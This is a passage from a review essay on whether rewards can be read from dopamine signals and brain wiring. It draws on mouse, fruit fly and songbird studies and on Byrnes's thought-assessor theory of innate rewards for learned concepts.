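The stricter test helps with cautious animals. In a simulation, an agent could go to either of two goals with the same average reward, one reliable and the other variable. It chose the reliable goal in nine runs out of ten. The method found both goals and showed that the one the agent usually avoided was more variable. An older method that matches only averages missed this difference.

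In real mice, average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, so each explains roughly 9% of the variation in the other. This was better than rival methods, but far too weak for inferring rewards from behaviour to replace recording dopamine. On a simulated running robot, where Wu and colleagues could check against the true answer, estimated and true average returns correlated at 0.92. The low correlation in mice might mean that the inferred rewards are wrong or that dopamine in this region isn't a reward, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

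Wu and colleagues also report that the inferred spread of rewards resembled the spread of dopamine. They partly built in this resemblance by choosing a lopsided family of curves, because earlier work had found dopamine signals to be lopsided. They claim only to have found a compatible reward function, not the mice's one true reward function.

### Errors that aren't about reward

Rewards can be read from dopamine only if dopamine encodes errors in predicting reward. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, this encoding is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially to the part called the nucleus accumbens. Other dopamine neurons can behave very differently.

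In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose the left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward, as expected. In the tail, or rear end, of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to the reward, and making the reward larger or smaller than usual had no significant effect.

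The movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice knew the movement well. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse turns left after a certain sound 80% of the time, another left turn gives an error of 0.2. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice after a particular sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice. The signal seems to build habits. In the researchers' model, it can't identify which actions lead to reward, but it can stabilise behaviour already learned through the reward system.

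Dopamine in the same region also responds to pain. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, played mice a tone and then gave them a mild shock to the feet. The dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to the first shock. Over five pairings, their response to the shock shrank and their response to the tone grew, as in the table but with a shock in place of the juice. They responded only weakly to rewards, and their activity did not dip when an expected shock failed to come. Mice that had lost these fibres learned less fear of the tone.

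A researcher who knew nothing about the region and applied the reward equation to it would conclude that mice enjoy electric shocks and unfamiliar turns. She could avoid this mistake by recording only in the nucleus accumbens, but prediction errors about things other than reward also appear there.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, showed rats pairs of meaningless cues, with A always before B and C always before D. No food was involved at this stage. Dopamine in the accumbens rose at every cue and the response faded with repetition, which could be loss of novelty, but it faded faster for B and D, the cues the rats could predict. When the researchers reversed the order for another group, so that B and D came first, the response to those two cues returned at once, which novelty can't explain because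 the rats had already seen them many times.

One could keep the reward interpretation by supposing that rats find surprise mildly rewarding. The reward would then depend on what each rat expects, and no list of good and bad events could capture it. Human dopamine may be a mixture too. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a study by Kishida and colleagues of fast dopamine changes in the human striatum, which combined errors about the reward people received with errors about rewards they might have received instead. (In songbirds, dopamine even follows errors in the bird's own singing.)

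### Looking back from the reward

More radically, dopamine in the accumbens might not encode reward prediction errors at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that when something important happens, an animal learns by searching its memory for what came before. On this account, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

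The probability that a tone leads to a reward (the forward link) can be very different from the probability that a reward was preceded by a tone (the backward link). If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the forward link is 10% and the backward link is 100%. The animal can use Bayes' rule to calculate the forward link by multiplying the backward link by the number of rewards per tone, which gives 100% × 0.1 = 10%.

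In most experiments the two accounts make similar predictions, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which they differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine encodes reward prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops, when the mice least expect a reward. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth was not simply due to their slowly learning that they liked sugar.

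In another test, the researchers stopped giving mice the sugar that had followed a sound. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the sound continued long afterwards. This fits the backward-looking account, in which an animal revises its memory of what comes before rewards only when it receives one.

Temporal-difference learning needs a description of the situations that the animal distinguishes, and theorists can choose that description freely. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the tests rule out only the conventional choices, and that another might still fit.

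Defenders of temporal-difference learning have since used this freedom. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which mice received rewards after a cue and extra rewards at other times. The mice's licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came unannounced, but did not change when a separate cue announced them. The backward-looking account predicts a decline in both cases, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of all rewards either way. A temporal-difference model can explain the difference if it includes a suitable separate representation of the wait between trials. If a reward may arrive at any moment during the wait, the cue raises expected reward by less.

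*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) responded with a new kind of test. Mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. One group then heard the first tone repeatedly without sugar until they ignored it. When the sugar returned, they relearned the link within a few trials. A second group had the same unrewarded trials, mixed with rewarded trials of the other tone. These mice relearned the link as slowly as if they had never known it, and 40% never relearned it. Receiving rewards without the first tone seemed to have erased the memory. Suppressing dopamine at those rewards preserved it.

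The memory still faded when the researchers gave a further group the rewarded trials in later sessions, after the mice had already learned to ignore the first tone. They ran this test because a defender could argue that the second group's training felt like the original situation, so the mice overwrote the old memory instead of storing the change under a new context. The result is hard to reconcile with that argument. Jeong and colleagues also found that the rewarded trials slowed the loss of licking to the unrewarded tone, apparently because the mice generalised from one tone to the other. Such generalisation might have masked a decline in the 2025 experiment with announced rewards.

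A related finding challenges models in which learning happens trial by trial. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. By this rule, mice learn as much from ten cue-reward pairings ten minutes apart as from a hundred pairings one minute apart.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. If the backward-looking account is right, dopamine could still be used to find rewards. In that account's version of the sugar experiment, the dopamine response to a random drop eventually settles close to the drop's value to the mouse. But researchers would need a different equation to recover the reward. They would also do better to study well-practised animals, whose dopamine signals reveal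 almost nothing about reward under temporal-difference theory.

If temporal-difference learning does explain dopamine, inferring rewards from it also requires choosing how to define the animal's situations, because each choice implies different values and therefore different rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa give the example of dopamine in the accumbens, which often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory did not predict this climb. Samuel Gershman showed that the theory can produce it if the animal's estimate of value rises more and more steeply as it gets closer, so the climb need not mean that each step towards the food is rewarding in itself.

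All these difficulties come from trying to separate reward from expectation after the brain has combined them. In the circuit that Schultz and colleagues proposed, information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons through separate inputs, and the neurons add it to the change in expected value. Recording from those inputs, or tracing where they come from, could show what the brain treats as rewarding without the need to subtract expectations. Researchers can trace these inputs most completely in the fruit fly, whose dopamine neurons appear in full wiring diagrams.

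## What does the fruit fly's mapped learning centre show?

A fruit fly can learn within minutes that a smell means sugar. It stores the memory in the *mushroom body*, a paired structure in its brain that researchers have mapped synapse by synapse. They can also switch many of its dopamine neurons on and off with light to test what those neurons do. This makes the mushroom body the best place to test whether a wiring diagram can reveal what an animal finds rewarding.

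### From odour to action

Aso, Hattori and colleagues identified the cell types of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, by searching 7,000 genetically modified lines of flies, each of which marks a different set of neurons (*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning*, 2014).

Receptor neurons on the antennae detect an odour, and their signals pass through 51 clusters of synapses in a region called the antennal lobe. Projection neurons then carry the signals to the lateral horn, which probably handles innate reactions to smells, and to the mushroom body, which handles learned ones. In the mushroom body, the signals reach about 2,000 *Kenyon cells*. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six projection neurons and fires only if several of them are active at once, so each odour activates only a small percentage of the cells.

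These connections differ from fly to fly, so the genes can't specify what a particular Kenyon cell stands for. The next stage is much the same in every fly. The Kenyon cells' long fibres run side by side through 15 *compartments*. In each compartment they connect to particular *output neurons*, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids something, and particular dopamine neurons release dopamine onto those connections. Aso and colleagues counted 21 types of output neuron and 20 types of dopamine neuron, and each dopamine type supplies only one or two compartments. Most of the dopamine neurons belong to a cluster called PAM, which generally responds to rewards. A much smaller cluster, PPL1, generally responds to punishments.

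A *connectome*, a map of every synapse between neurons, later corrected some of this. In *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) used electron microscope images of one female's brain and counted 1,927 Kenyon cells on one side. They found one more type of dopamine neuron and described 14 "atypical" types of output neuron, 12 of them new, that combine signals from Kenyon cells with signals from elsewhere in the brain. At least five of these connect directly to neurons that control movement. The Kenyon cells' inputs were less random than they had seemed, and about 8% of the cells respond mainly to sight rather than smell.

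### Learning by weakening synapses

When dopamine reaches a compartment just after an odour, it weakens the synapses between the Kenyon cells the odour activated and that compartment's output neurons. Sugar triggers dopamine release mainly in compartments whose output neurons promote *avoidance*. This weakens the fly's tendency to avoid the odour, so the fly learns to approach it. A shock mainly weakens connections to output neurons that promote approach, so the fly learns to avoid the odour.

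Suppose an odour activates ten Kenyon cells, and each has a synapse of strength 1 onto an approach neuron and another onto an avoidance neuron. The two drives are equal, so the fly is indifferent. If dopamine then weakens the ten synapses in one neuron's compartment to 0.4 each, the fly favours the behaviour that the other neuron promotes.

| Odour | What the fly has experienced | Drive to approach | Drive to avoid | Net approach |
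|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing yet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First | Sugar with this odour | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| First | Shock with this odour | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Second | Sugar with the first odour | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the second odour shares one of its ten Kenyon cells with the first, so the fly's new liking for the first odour hardly spreads to the second. This is why it helps that each odour activates so few cells.

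The output neurons also affect one another. One that promotes approach, MBON11, inhibits several neurons that promote avoidance. A shock weakens MBON11's response to the odour, which reduces approach and lets the avoidance neurons respond more strongly.

Timing matters as well. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, summarise the experimental results in a rule for how a synapse's strength w changes:

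dw/dt = D̄K − K̄D.

K is the activity of the Kenyon cell, D is the activity of the compartment's dopamine neuron, and a bar marks a fading trace of that cell's recent activity. Suppose the odour has gone and its trace has faded to 0.5 when a dopamine burst of size 1 arrives. The synapse then weakens at a rate of 0.5. If the dopamine comes first and the odour arrives when the dopamine trace has faded to 0.5, the synapse strengthens at the same rate.

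The rule doesn't include the output neuron's activity or any measure of whether the fly acted well. What the fly learns about good and bad therefore depends on when and where dopamine arrives, so the inputs to the dopamine neurons are the natural place to look for a reward function.

### What feeds the dopamine neurons

Recordings had shown that some dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water or shocks, but not how those signals reached them. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* (Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues, 2020) traced 821 neurons that connect to at least one of three types of dopamine neuron, two mostly rewarding and one punishing. Of the 275 inputs traced to the punishing neuron, 168 connected to neither of the rewarding types. Only 44 of the 821 connected to all three.

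A connection alone doesn't show whether its signal represents something good, so Otto and colleagues tested some of the inputs by activating them with light while flies smelled an odour. Some inputs made the odour attractive afterwards and others made it aversive, mostly as expected from the dopamine neurons they connected to. The researchers also blocked neurons that probably carry taste signals. Blocking one group abolished the flies' memory for sugar but spared their memory for a bitter taste, and blocking either of two other groups did the opposite.

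The 20 dopamine neurons that supply one compartment, γ5, form five subtypes with different inputs. Flies needed some of these neurons to learn about sugar. They needed others, probably a subtype of three neurons, to lose their fear of an odour when an expected shock didn't come. A recording that pooled all 20 would therefore mix signals about sugar with signals of relief.

Li and colleagues extended the analysis to every dopamine neuron in the mushroom body and found about 40 groups that might have different functions. In one compartment, some dopamine neurons share inputs with punishment neurons and others with reward neurons. Taste signals reach the dopamine neurons fairly directly, but most of the strong inputs come from deeper in the brain and probably carry information that other circuits have already evaluated. Tracing the inputs therefore solves only part of the problem, because researchers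 still have to work out how those earlier circuits determine what counts as good.

The connectome also shows that all five of the main punishment neurons and 99 of the 150 PAM neurons receive direct feedback from output neurons, whose activity reflects what the fly has already learned. This feedback could stop the fly from learning the same thing twice, much as a reward prediction error shrinks once an animal expects its reward. An anatomist can distinguish these connections from the dopamine neurons' other inputs, unlike in a dopamine recording, where reward and expectation are already combined. But the distinction is incomplete, because output neurons also influence dopamine neurons through many intermediate cells that carry other signals.

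### How an odour becomes a reward

Feedback also allows *second-order conditioning*, in which an animal learns from a cue that has become rewarding. In *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, Yamada, Bushey and colleagues (2023) first trained hungry flies to associate an odour with sugar. A day later, they gave the flies 20 seconds of a new odour followed by 10 seconds of the first one, with no sugar. After five rounds, the flies preferred the new odour to a control odour, although neither had ever been paired with food.

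To find out which memory made this possible, the researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons in different compartments instead of giving the flies sugar. Only a memory in the α1 compartment still allowed the flies to learn about a new odour a day later. Using the connectome, the researchers then found one cell type, SMP108, that links α1's output neurons to dopamine neurons in other compartments. After the first odour became a cue for sugar, SMP108 responded to it more strongly. Activating SMP108 released dopamine in several compartments, and flies needed SMP108 for second-order conditioning.

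This is a specific mechanism for turning a primary reward into a secondary one, but the fly's secondary reward was short-lived. In one experiment, learning peaked at the third training session and then declined, and the memory of the new odour faded within a day. Money keeps its appeal for much longer, so human secondary rewards probably need more than this mechanism.

Li and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to *actor-critic* methods in machine learning, in which one component (the critic) learns to estimate value and another (the actor) uses changes in that estimate to learn which actions to take. Some output neurons might work as critics as well as driving behaviour directly, but Li and colleagues say experiments will have to determine which, if any, do.

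### A prediction error spread over many neurons

The fly's dopamine neurons receive so many different inputs that they are unlikely to all carry the same reward prediction error. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar built a model to find out what they might carry instead. Their model has 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons, 60 feedback neurons and 200 Kenyon cells, 20 of which respond to any given odour.

The model's training had two phases. In the first, which represents evolution and development, gradient descent set the connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons. The loss was the squared difference between the network's rating of an odour and the correct rating, plus a small penalty for excess dopamine activity. In the second phase, those connections stayed fixed, and the network could learn about new odours only through the dopamine rule above.

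Networks with feedback learned simple pairings of odour and reward, unlearned them when the reward stopped, and succeeded at second-order conditioning. Networks without feedback could learn the simple pairings if the researchers optimised them for that task alone. When optimised for all three tasks, these networks failed at the two harder ones and got even the simple pairings wrong 42% of the time.

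The model's dopamine neurons responded to different mixtures of events, and a reward prediction error appeared only as a pattern across the population. For example, suppose one neuron's activity equals the prediction error plus the novelty of the odour, and another's equals the error minus the novelty. If a new odour (novelty 1) comes with surprising sugar (error 1), their activities are 2 and 0. If the new odour comes alone (error 0), they are 1 and −1, where a negative number means firing below the normal rate. The average of the two neurons equals the prediction error in both cases, although neither neuron signals it alone.

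The model shows that such a code could work and that an optimising process can find it. It doesn't reveal the fly's own objective, because Jiang and Litwin-Kumar supplied the correct ratings themselves. They also left most connections free instead of copying them from the connectome, so the model's mixtures of signals may not match those in a real fly.

### From the map to a reward function

A reward function for the fly would have to specify how good or bad each situation is, given the fly's current needs. The connectome leaves out much of what this requires. Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't show electrical connections between neurons, or chemicals that diffuse through the brain and act at a distance. It also doesn't show which neurons tend to fire together, and an input with many synapses may have little effect if its cells are rarely active at the same time.

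The missing chemicals are a serious gap because hunger and thirst seem to act on the dopamine neurons largely through them. A map that shows how water signals reach these neurons, but not how thirst changes the signals' effect, gives only part of the reward rule.

Experimenters can add some of the missing information by activating neurons and watching what the fly does. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) activated the PAM neurons together. As expected, flies were later attracted to an odour that had been paired with the activation. But the activation itself seemed unpleasant. Flies ate less from a sugar source when feeding there activated the neurons, and they avoided the parts of an arena where light activated the neurons. They also walked faster and turned more, much as they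 do when their bitter-sensing neurons are activated. The feeding result held for weaker sugar, hungrier flies and both sexes.

Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues think both effects probably come from the same output neurons. Dopamine may directly excite a neuron that promotes avoidance while weakening that neuron's connections from the Kenyon cells. The fly would then move away immediately but be more attracted to the odour later. The activation would look like a punishment to someone inferring rewards from what the flies avoided, but like a reward to someone inferring them from what the flies learned. The second interpretation fits the meaning of reward in reinforcement learning. The conflict may be partly artificial, since activating smaller groups of PAM neurons produced learned attraction without the immediate aversion, and some groups made flies eat more.

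Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, tested how strong an artificial reward could be. They activated about 130 mostly rewarding dopamine neurons, along with some other cells, while hungry flies smelled an odour. The flies then chose between that odour, now accompanied by repeated 90-volt shocks, and a different odour without shocks. About half chose the odour with shocks, even when the test lasted a minute. Flies trained with real sugar instead increasingly avoided the sugar-paired odour once the shocks began. In another test, hungry flies preferred the odour paired with the artificial reward to a tube lined with edible sugar.

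Jovanoski and colleagues conclude that the odour had a high value and that the reward neurons had also suppressed the punishment neurons. When the researchers activated the reward neurons for two minutes without any odour, the flies became worse at avoiding shocks and less interested in sugar. Giving hungry flies sugar for two minutes did not weaken their avoidance of shocks. An observer who assumed that the shocks were as unpleasant as ever would therefore overestimate the value of the artificial reward.

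Activating only the dopamine neurons of two sets of compartments, β′2 and γ4, was enough to produce this behaviour. Jovanoski and colleagues used the connectome to find 1,996 neurons upstream of the 86 dopamine neurons in β′2, γ4 and the neighbouring γ5. They propose that the light imitated many kinds of reward at once and bypassed the controls that normally tie each reward to a need. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the circuit's capabilities than of what flies ordinarily want.

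Researchers can test dopamine neurons one at a time in larvae, because only eight pairs supply the larval mushroom bodies. Weber, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, recorded from the four types that signal punishment. Weak salt, strong salt and sugar all activated one type, while only strong salt activated two others. None of the three activated the fourth type, and sugar reduced its activity.

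In *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026) activated three of these types one at a time. Some larvae smelled an odour during the activation, and others smelled it at a different time. None of the three types made larvae dislike an odour paired with its activation. Instead, larvae grew fonder of an odour presented separately, as if it meant safety. Activating two of the types together, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1, produced both kinds of memory. Several of the neurons also made larvae bend more and crawl more slowly.

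If each neuron contributed a fixed amount of punishment, two neurons that produced no dislike alone should produce none together. A threshold could explain the result if only the combined signal was strong enough to create a dislike, but then adding up a score for each neuron wouldn't give the total punishment. For two of the types, larvae also showed the memories only if the neuron was active again during the test. When the researchers used a different light-sensitive protein, the larvae showed these memories even when tested in the dark. The effects were small, so Toshima and colleagues pooled their repeated experiments to separate the two kinds of memory, and the details could change with more data.

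### Many predictors instead of one reward

Steven Byrnes's interpretation of the mushroom body makes this variety less surprising. He sees it as a set of separate predictors, one for each output neuron, that learn by supervision. In supervised learning, the training signal indicates what the output should have been, whereas a reward indicates only how well things went. For example, if an animal's mouth fills with salt, it should have started salivating a moment earlier. A signal from its taste system could train a salivation predictor to respond sooner next time, whether or not the animal wanted the salt.

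Byrnes thinks dopamine does both jobs in mammals and regards the fly as an especially clear case of supervised learning. In his account, the Kenyon cells supply information about the situation, dopamine supplies the correction, and the output neuron learns to signal an event before it happens. A compartment that detects novelty fits this account well. A new odour activates the compartment's output neuron and dopamine neuron together, and the dopamine weakens the odour's connection to the output neuron, so the response fades as the odour becomes familiar. The dopamine here works as a correction, signalling that the smell needs no alarm, and doesn't have to be a reward.

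The connectome offers some support for the idea that each training signal suits a particular output. Li and colleagues found that compartments whose output neurons connect to similar targets tend to have dopamine neurons with similar inputs. In their simulations, a learner that had to judge sights and smells separately learned more efficiently when each sense had its own dopamine signal.

Byrnes leaves open whether dopamine carries the correct answer or only the error, and whether it means that the output neuron should have fired or stayed quiet. Each possibility implies a different target for the same recording. The compartments also depend on one another more than separate predictors would, since a memory in α1 can train other compartments, and two larval neurons can together produce learning that neither produces alone. In most of the experiments, the fly only had to approach or avoid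 something. Output neurons control that choice jointly, so a more general signal of good and bad could explain much of the same behaviour.

It's also uncertain how far the account extends to mammals. The last common ancestor of flies and mammals lived roughly 600 million years ago. Byrnes finds it useful to compare their circuits, but leaves open whether the resemblance comes from shared ancestry.

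If Byrnes is right about the fly, researchers who look for a single reward function in the mushroom body are looking for the wrong thing. They would need to find each predictor's target instead, which may be feasible for about 35 types of output neuron that mostly deal with things like food, water and danger. The predictors he proposes in mammals, which he calls thought assessors, would have to handle much less tangible things.

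## How can innate rewards refer to learned concepts?

A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will probably feel ashamed. Marblestone uses this example in his Asterisk essay because it looks like a problem for Byrnes's theory. In that theory, the bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, whose mostly innate circuits don't represent science or colleagues. She learned those concepts during her life, and they are stored in cortical neurons that her genes could not have specified in advance, so the theory has to explain how they trigger an innate reaction.

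The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name *symbol grounding problem* to the question of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes applies the term to the brain in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). He compares a person's knowledge to an enormous store of unlabelled data, some of which has to trigger the right social reactions. He points out that saying the brain learns this connection doesn't fully explain it, because learning needs a training signal, and something has to calculate that signal.

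### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly link innate rewards to learned concepts. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say which parts of the network will hold it, so nobody can write a program that counts the trees the AI believes exist.

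Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolution faced the same obstacle. He infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death, family or someone of higher status and responds with fear or reward, since even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. Genes could build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the retina arrive along predictable paths.

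Innate circuitry could find a learned concept by its location if concepts developed in the same relative places in everyone. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would fail in them, so it can't explain why they care about other people. This is a good argument against fixed locations, but Turner accepts that evolution could have built a detector in some other way. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

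A commenter on the essay objected that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, which older circuits already control. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can activate those circuits. Turner asked for evidence that this gives genes access to abstract concepts.

His argument leaves a gap, because genes don't have to specify where a concept is if they can supply examples of it. An innate circuit that reacts to real spiders marks the moments when a spider is probably present, and a learning process can then find the cortical neurons that tend to be active at those moments. If the brain works like this, engineers might be able to connect an AI's rewards to its learned concepts in a similar way.

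### How a thought assessor learns

Byrnes develops this solution most fully in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It begins with crude innate detectors. For example, a region of the brainstem might raise the heart rate in response to anything small that skitters, including some harmless insects. A *thought assessor* receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict this reaction. Its prediction can then trigger the reaction even when the detector is not active.

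For example, suppose an assessor receives signals from one group of neurons that represents spiders and another that represents the bath. Its prediction is the sum of the active groups' weights. After each event, it changes those weights by 0.4 times the error.

| Event | Predicted arousal | Actual arousal | Spider weight afterwards | Bath weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the bath | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
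| Empty bath | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Spider on a wall | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

With more such events, the spider weight approaches 1 and the bath weight approaches 0. If someone then tells the person that a spider is behind her, her heart races although she can't see it. No gene specified which neurons would represent spiders or the word "spider".

The assessor could still learn the wrong thing if the person was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared. Byrnes proposes that the innate detector also pulls the person's attention to the spider, so the cortex represents the spider when the assessor learns. He thinks learning mostly stops while the person is only imagining things. This would also prevent harmless daydreams about spiders from erasing the association.

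The same arrangement could explain why small children fear strangers. In Byrnes's sketch, innate detectors signal that an adult is near, and the brainstem produces fear unless the assessors predict safety. If the stranger stays and plays, and nothing bad happens, the fear subsides. The assessors then learn to predict safety around that person, so the child is relaxed when they next meet. Byrnes offers this as practice in applying the theory and doesn't insist that it happens in humans.

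He is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and places most of the predictors in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens. Nobody has traced a complete human example from detector to assessor to reaction, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". There is better evidence for innate social drives. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company.

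Shame requires a further mechanism because it depends on what another person feels. Byrnes proposes how the steering subsystem could detect another person's feelings, but he considers this proposal more speculative. His accounts of compassion and the desire for approval also depend on it.

### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes's most detailed example is laughter. *A Theory of Laughter* (revised 2024) starts from the old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals fight for practice, and the signal helps keep a mock fight from becoming a real one. Byrnes proposes that a circuit, probably in the hypothalamus, produces laughter when it receives some evidence that the stakes are high, as in a dangerous situation, and stronger evidence that they are low.

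Tickling needs very little learning. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable place, such as the front of the neck, startles a child, while the presence of people she trusts signals safety. She can't tickle herself because her own touch doesn't startle her. If the tickling becomes too intense, the alarm outweighs her sense of safety and she pushes the hand away.

As she grows up, words can cause the same mild alarm. No innate detector could recognise an awkward question, but assessors that have learned to predict arousal can respond once she understands what someone has asked. Most laughter in conversation has little to do with jokes. When the psychologist Robert Provine studied people in public places, his assistants judged only 10–20% of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous. A typical remark before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!" Byrnes's rule can accommodate laughter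 without jokes because it requires only a little tension in safe company.

Byrnes suggests that jokes can cause laughter partly because of timing. In one well-known joke, a hunter phones the emergency services and says that his friend is dead. The operator tells him to make sure first, and then hears a shot. "Make sure he's dead" can mean to check, as in a medical emergency, or to kill, as on a hunt. Byrnes suggests that the listener flips between the two readings, and that the emergency raises arousal while the hunt signals that all is normal. Thoughts can change several times a second, but arousal takes a second or two to fade, so both signals reach the laughter circuit together. Another assessor may learn to predict laughter itself, in which case people also laugh because a situation resembles earlier ones that made them laugh.

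Some evidence supports an innate core for play and laughter. Rats still play much as other rats do after surgeons remove their cortex. *Researchers tickle rats to identify part of the brain critical for laughter*, a 2023 report by Medical Xpress, describes experiments by Gloveli and colleagues, who found that the periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain, is essential for play and laughter in rats. In people, *Exploration of the neural correlates of ticklish laughter* (2012) compared brain scans taken during tickling with published results on humour, and found that tickling and humour involve a common set of centres beneath the cortex.

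Byrnes thinks the periaqueductal gray receives commands from the circuit that applies his rule, but says nobody has identified that circuit. He suggests looking for it by tracing the inputs to the periaqueductal gray. Marblestone's claim that researchers have found the circuits Byrnes predicted is therefore too strong.

The rule is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. Byrnes originally also required evidence of a social situation, but dropped that requirement partly because it didn't match an autistic reader's experience. He admits that his answers to other counterexamples might look like special pleading. So far, laughter illustrates well how an innate reaction could come to respond to abstract ideas, but it is a weak test of whether thought assessors are responsible.

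### A reward for singing the right note

Songbirds provide stronger evidence that learned content can enter a reward signal. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, then practises until his own song resembles it. He receives no food for singing a note correctly, and the correct notes can differ from bird to bird.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made adult finches hear apparent mistakes in their own singing. While a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond snippet of other sound over it. The researchers recorded 125 neurons from 26 birds in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons. Seventeen of the neurons responded to the apparent errors, with firing that fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the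 computer left the syllable undistorted, their firing rose by an average of 77% at the moment when the distortion would have come.

The rise in firing was larger when the bird had learned to expect distortion more often, as with a reward prediction error. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the first syllable was left undistorted and by 22% when the second was.

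Gadagkar and colleagues tested whether the distortions were simply unpleasant to hear by playing each bird normal and distorted recordings of its own song while it was silent. The error neurons did not respond differently to the two. Distortion affected these neurons only when the bird was singing, presumably because it then had something to compare the sound with.

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary song practice without artificial errors. They followed 25 syllables in six young birds and measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song. They compared each attempt at a syllable with the average of the previous 11. Suppose an attempt is 4 units away from the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine should rise if the recent attempts averaged 5 units away, because the bird has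 improved, but should fall after the same sound if they averaged 3.

Dopamine rose significantly after the relatively best attempts at 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the relatively worst attempts at all 25. Later attempts moved towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues note that proving dopamine causes song learning would require experiments that switch it on or off during development.

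They mainly measured how close the singing was to each bird's own adult song, so the link to the tutor is partly indirect. However, when a young bird was adding a feature of the tutor's syllable to its own, dopamine was higher for attempts that contained the feature.

The signal also depends on the bird's audience. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) found that a standardised measure of the dopamine response to song errors fell from 7.4 when males sang alone to 3.4 when they sang to a female. The female's calls during the song now caused strong dopamine release in Area X, but recorded calls did not reliably do so. The dopamine response to a light that signalled water also shrank, although the birds were thirsty. Roeser and colleagues don't know what causes the switch, but suggest that the hypothalamus may set the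 bird's priorities.

Marblestone thinks the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses it to train its singing. The experiments support the general idea that a brain can generate rewards by comparing behaviour with something it has learned, but they don't show that the comparison works as Byrnes proposes, by predicting an innate reaction.

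*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) models a different mechanism, in which a network in the auditory part of the brain learns to cancel the tutor's song, using timing signals from the areas that control singing. After learning, the correct note causes little activity and a wrong note causes more, so the same circuit stores the memory and measures the error. The bird doesn't need an innate reaction that marks each note as good or bad. The error signal was enough to train a simple artificial agent to copy recordings of adult songs. The version of the model that best matched recordings from real finches learned through inhibitory neurons.

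### Hands and gaze

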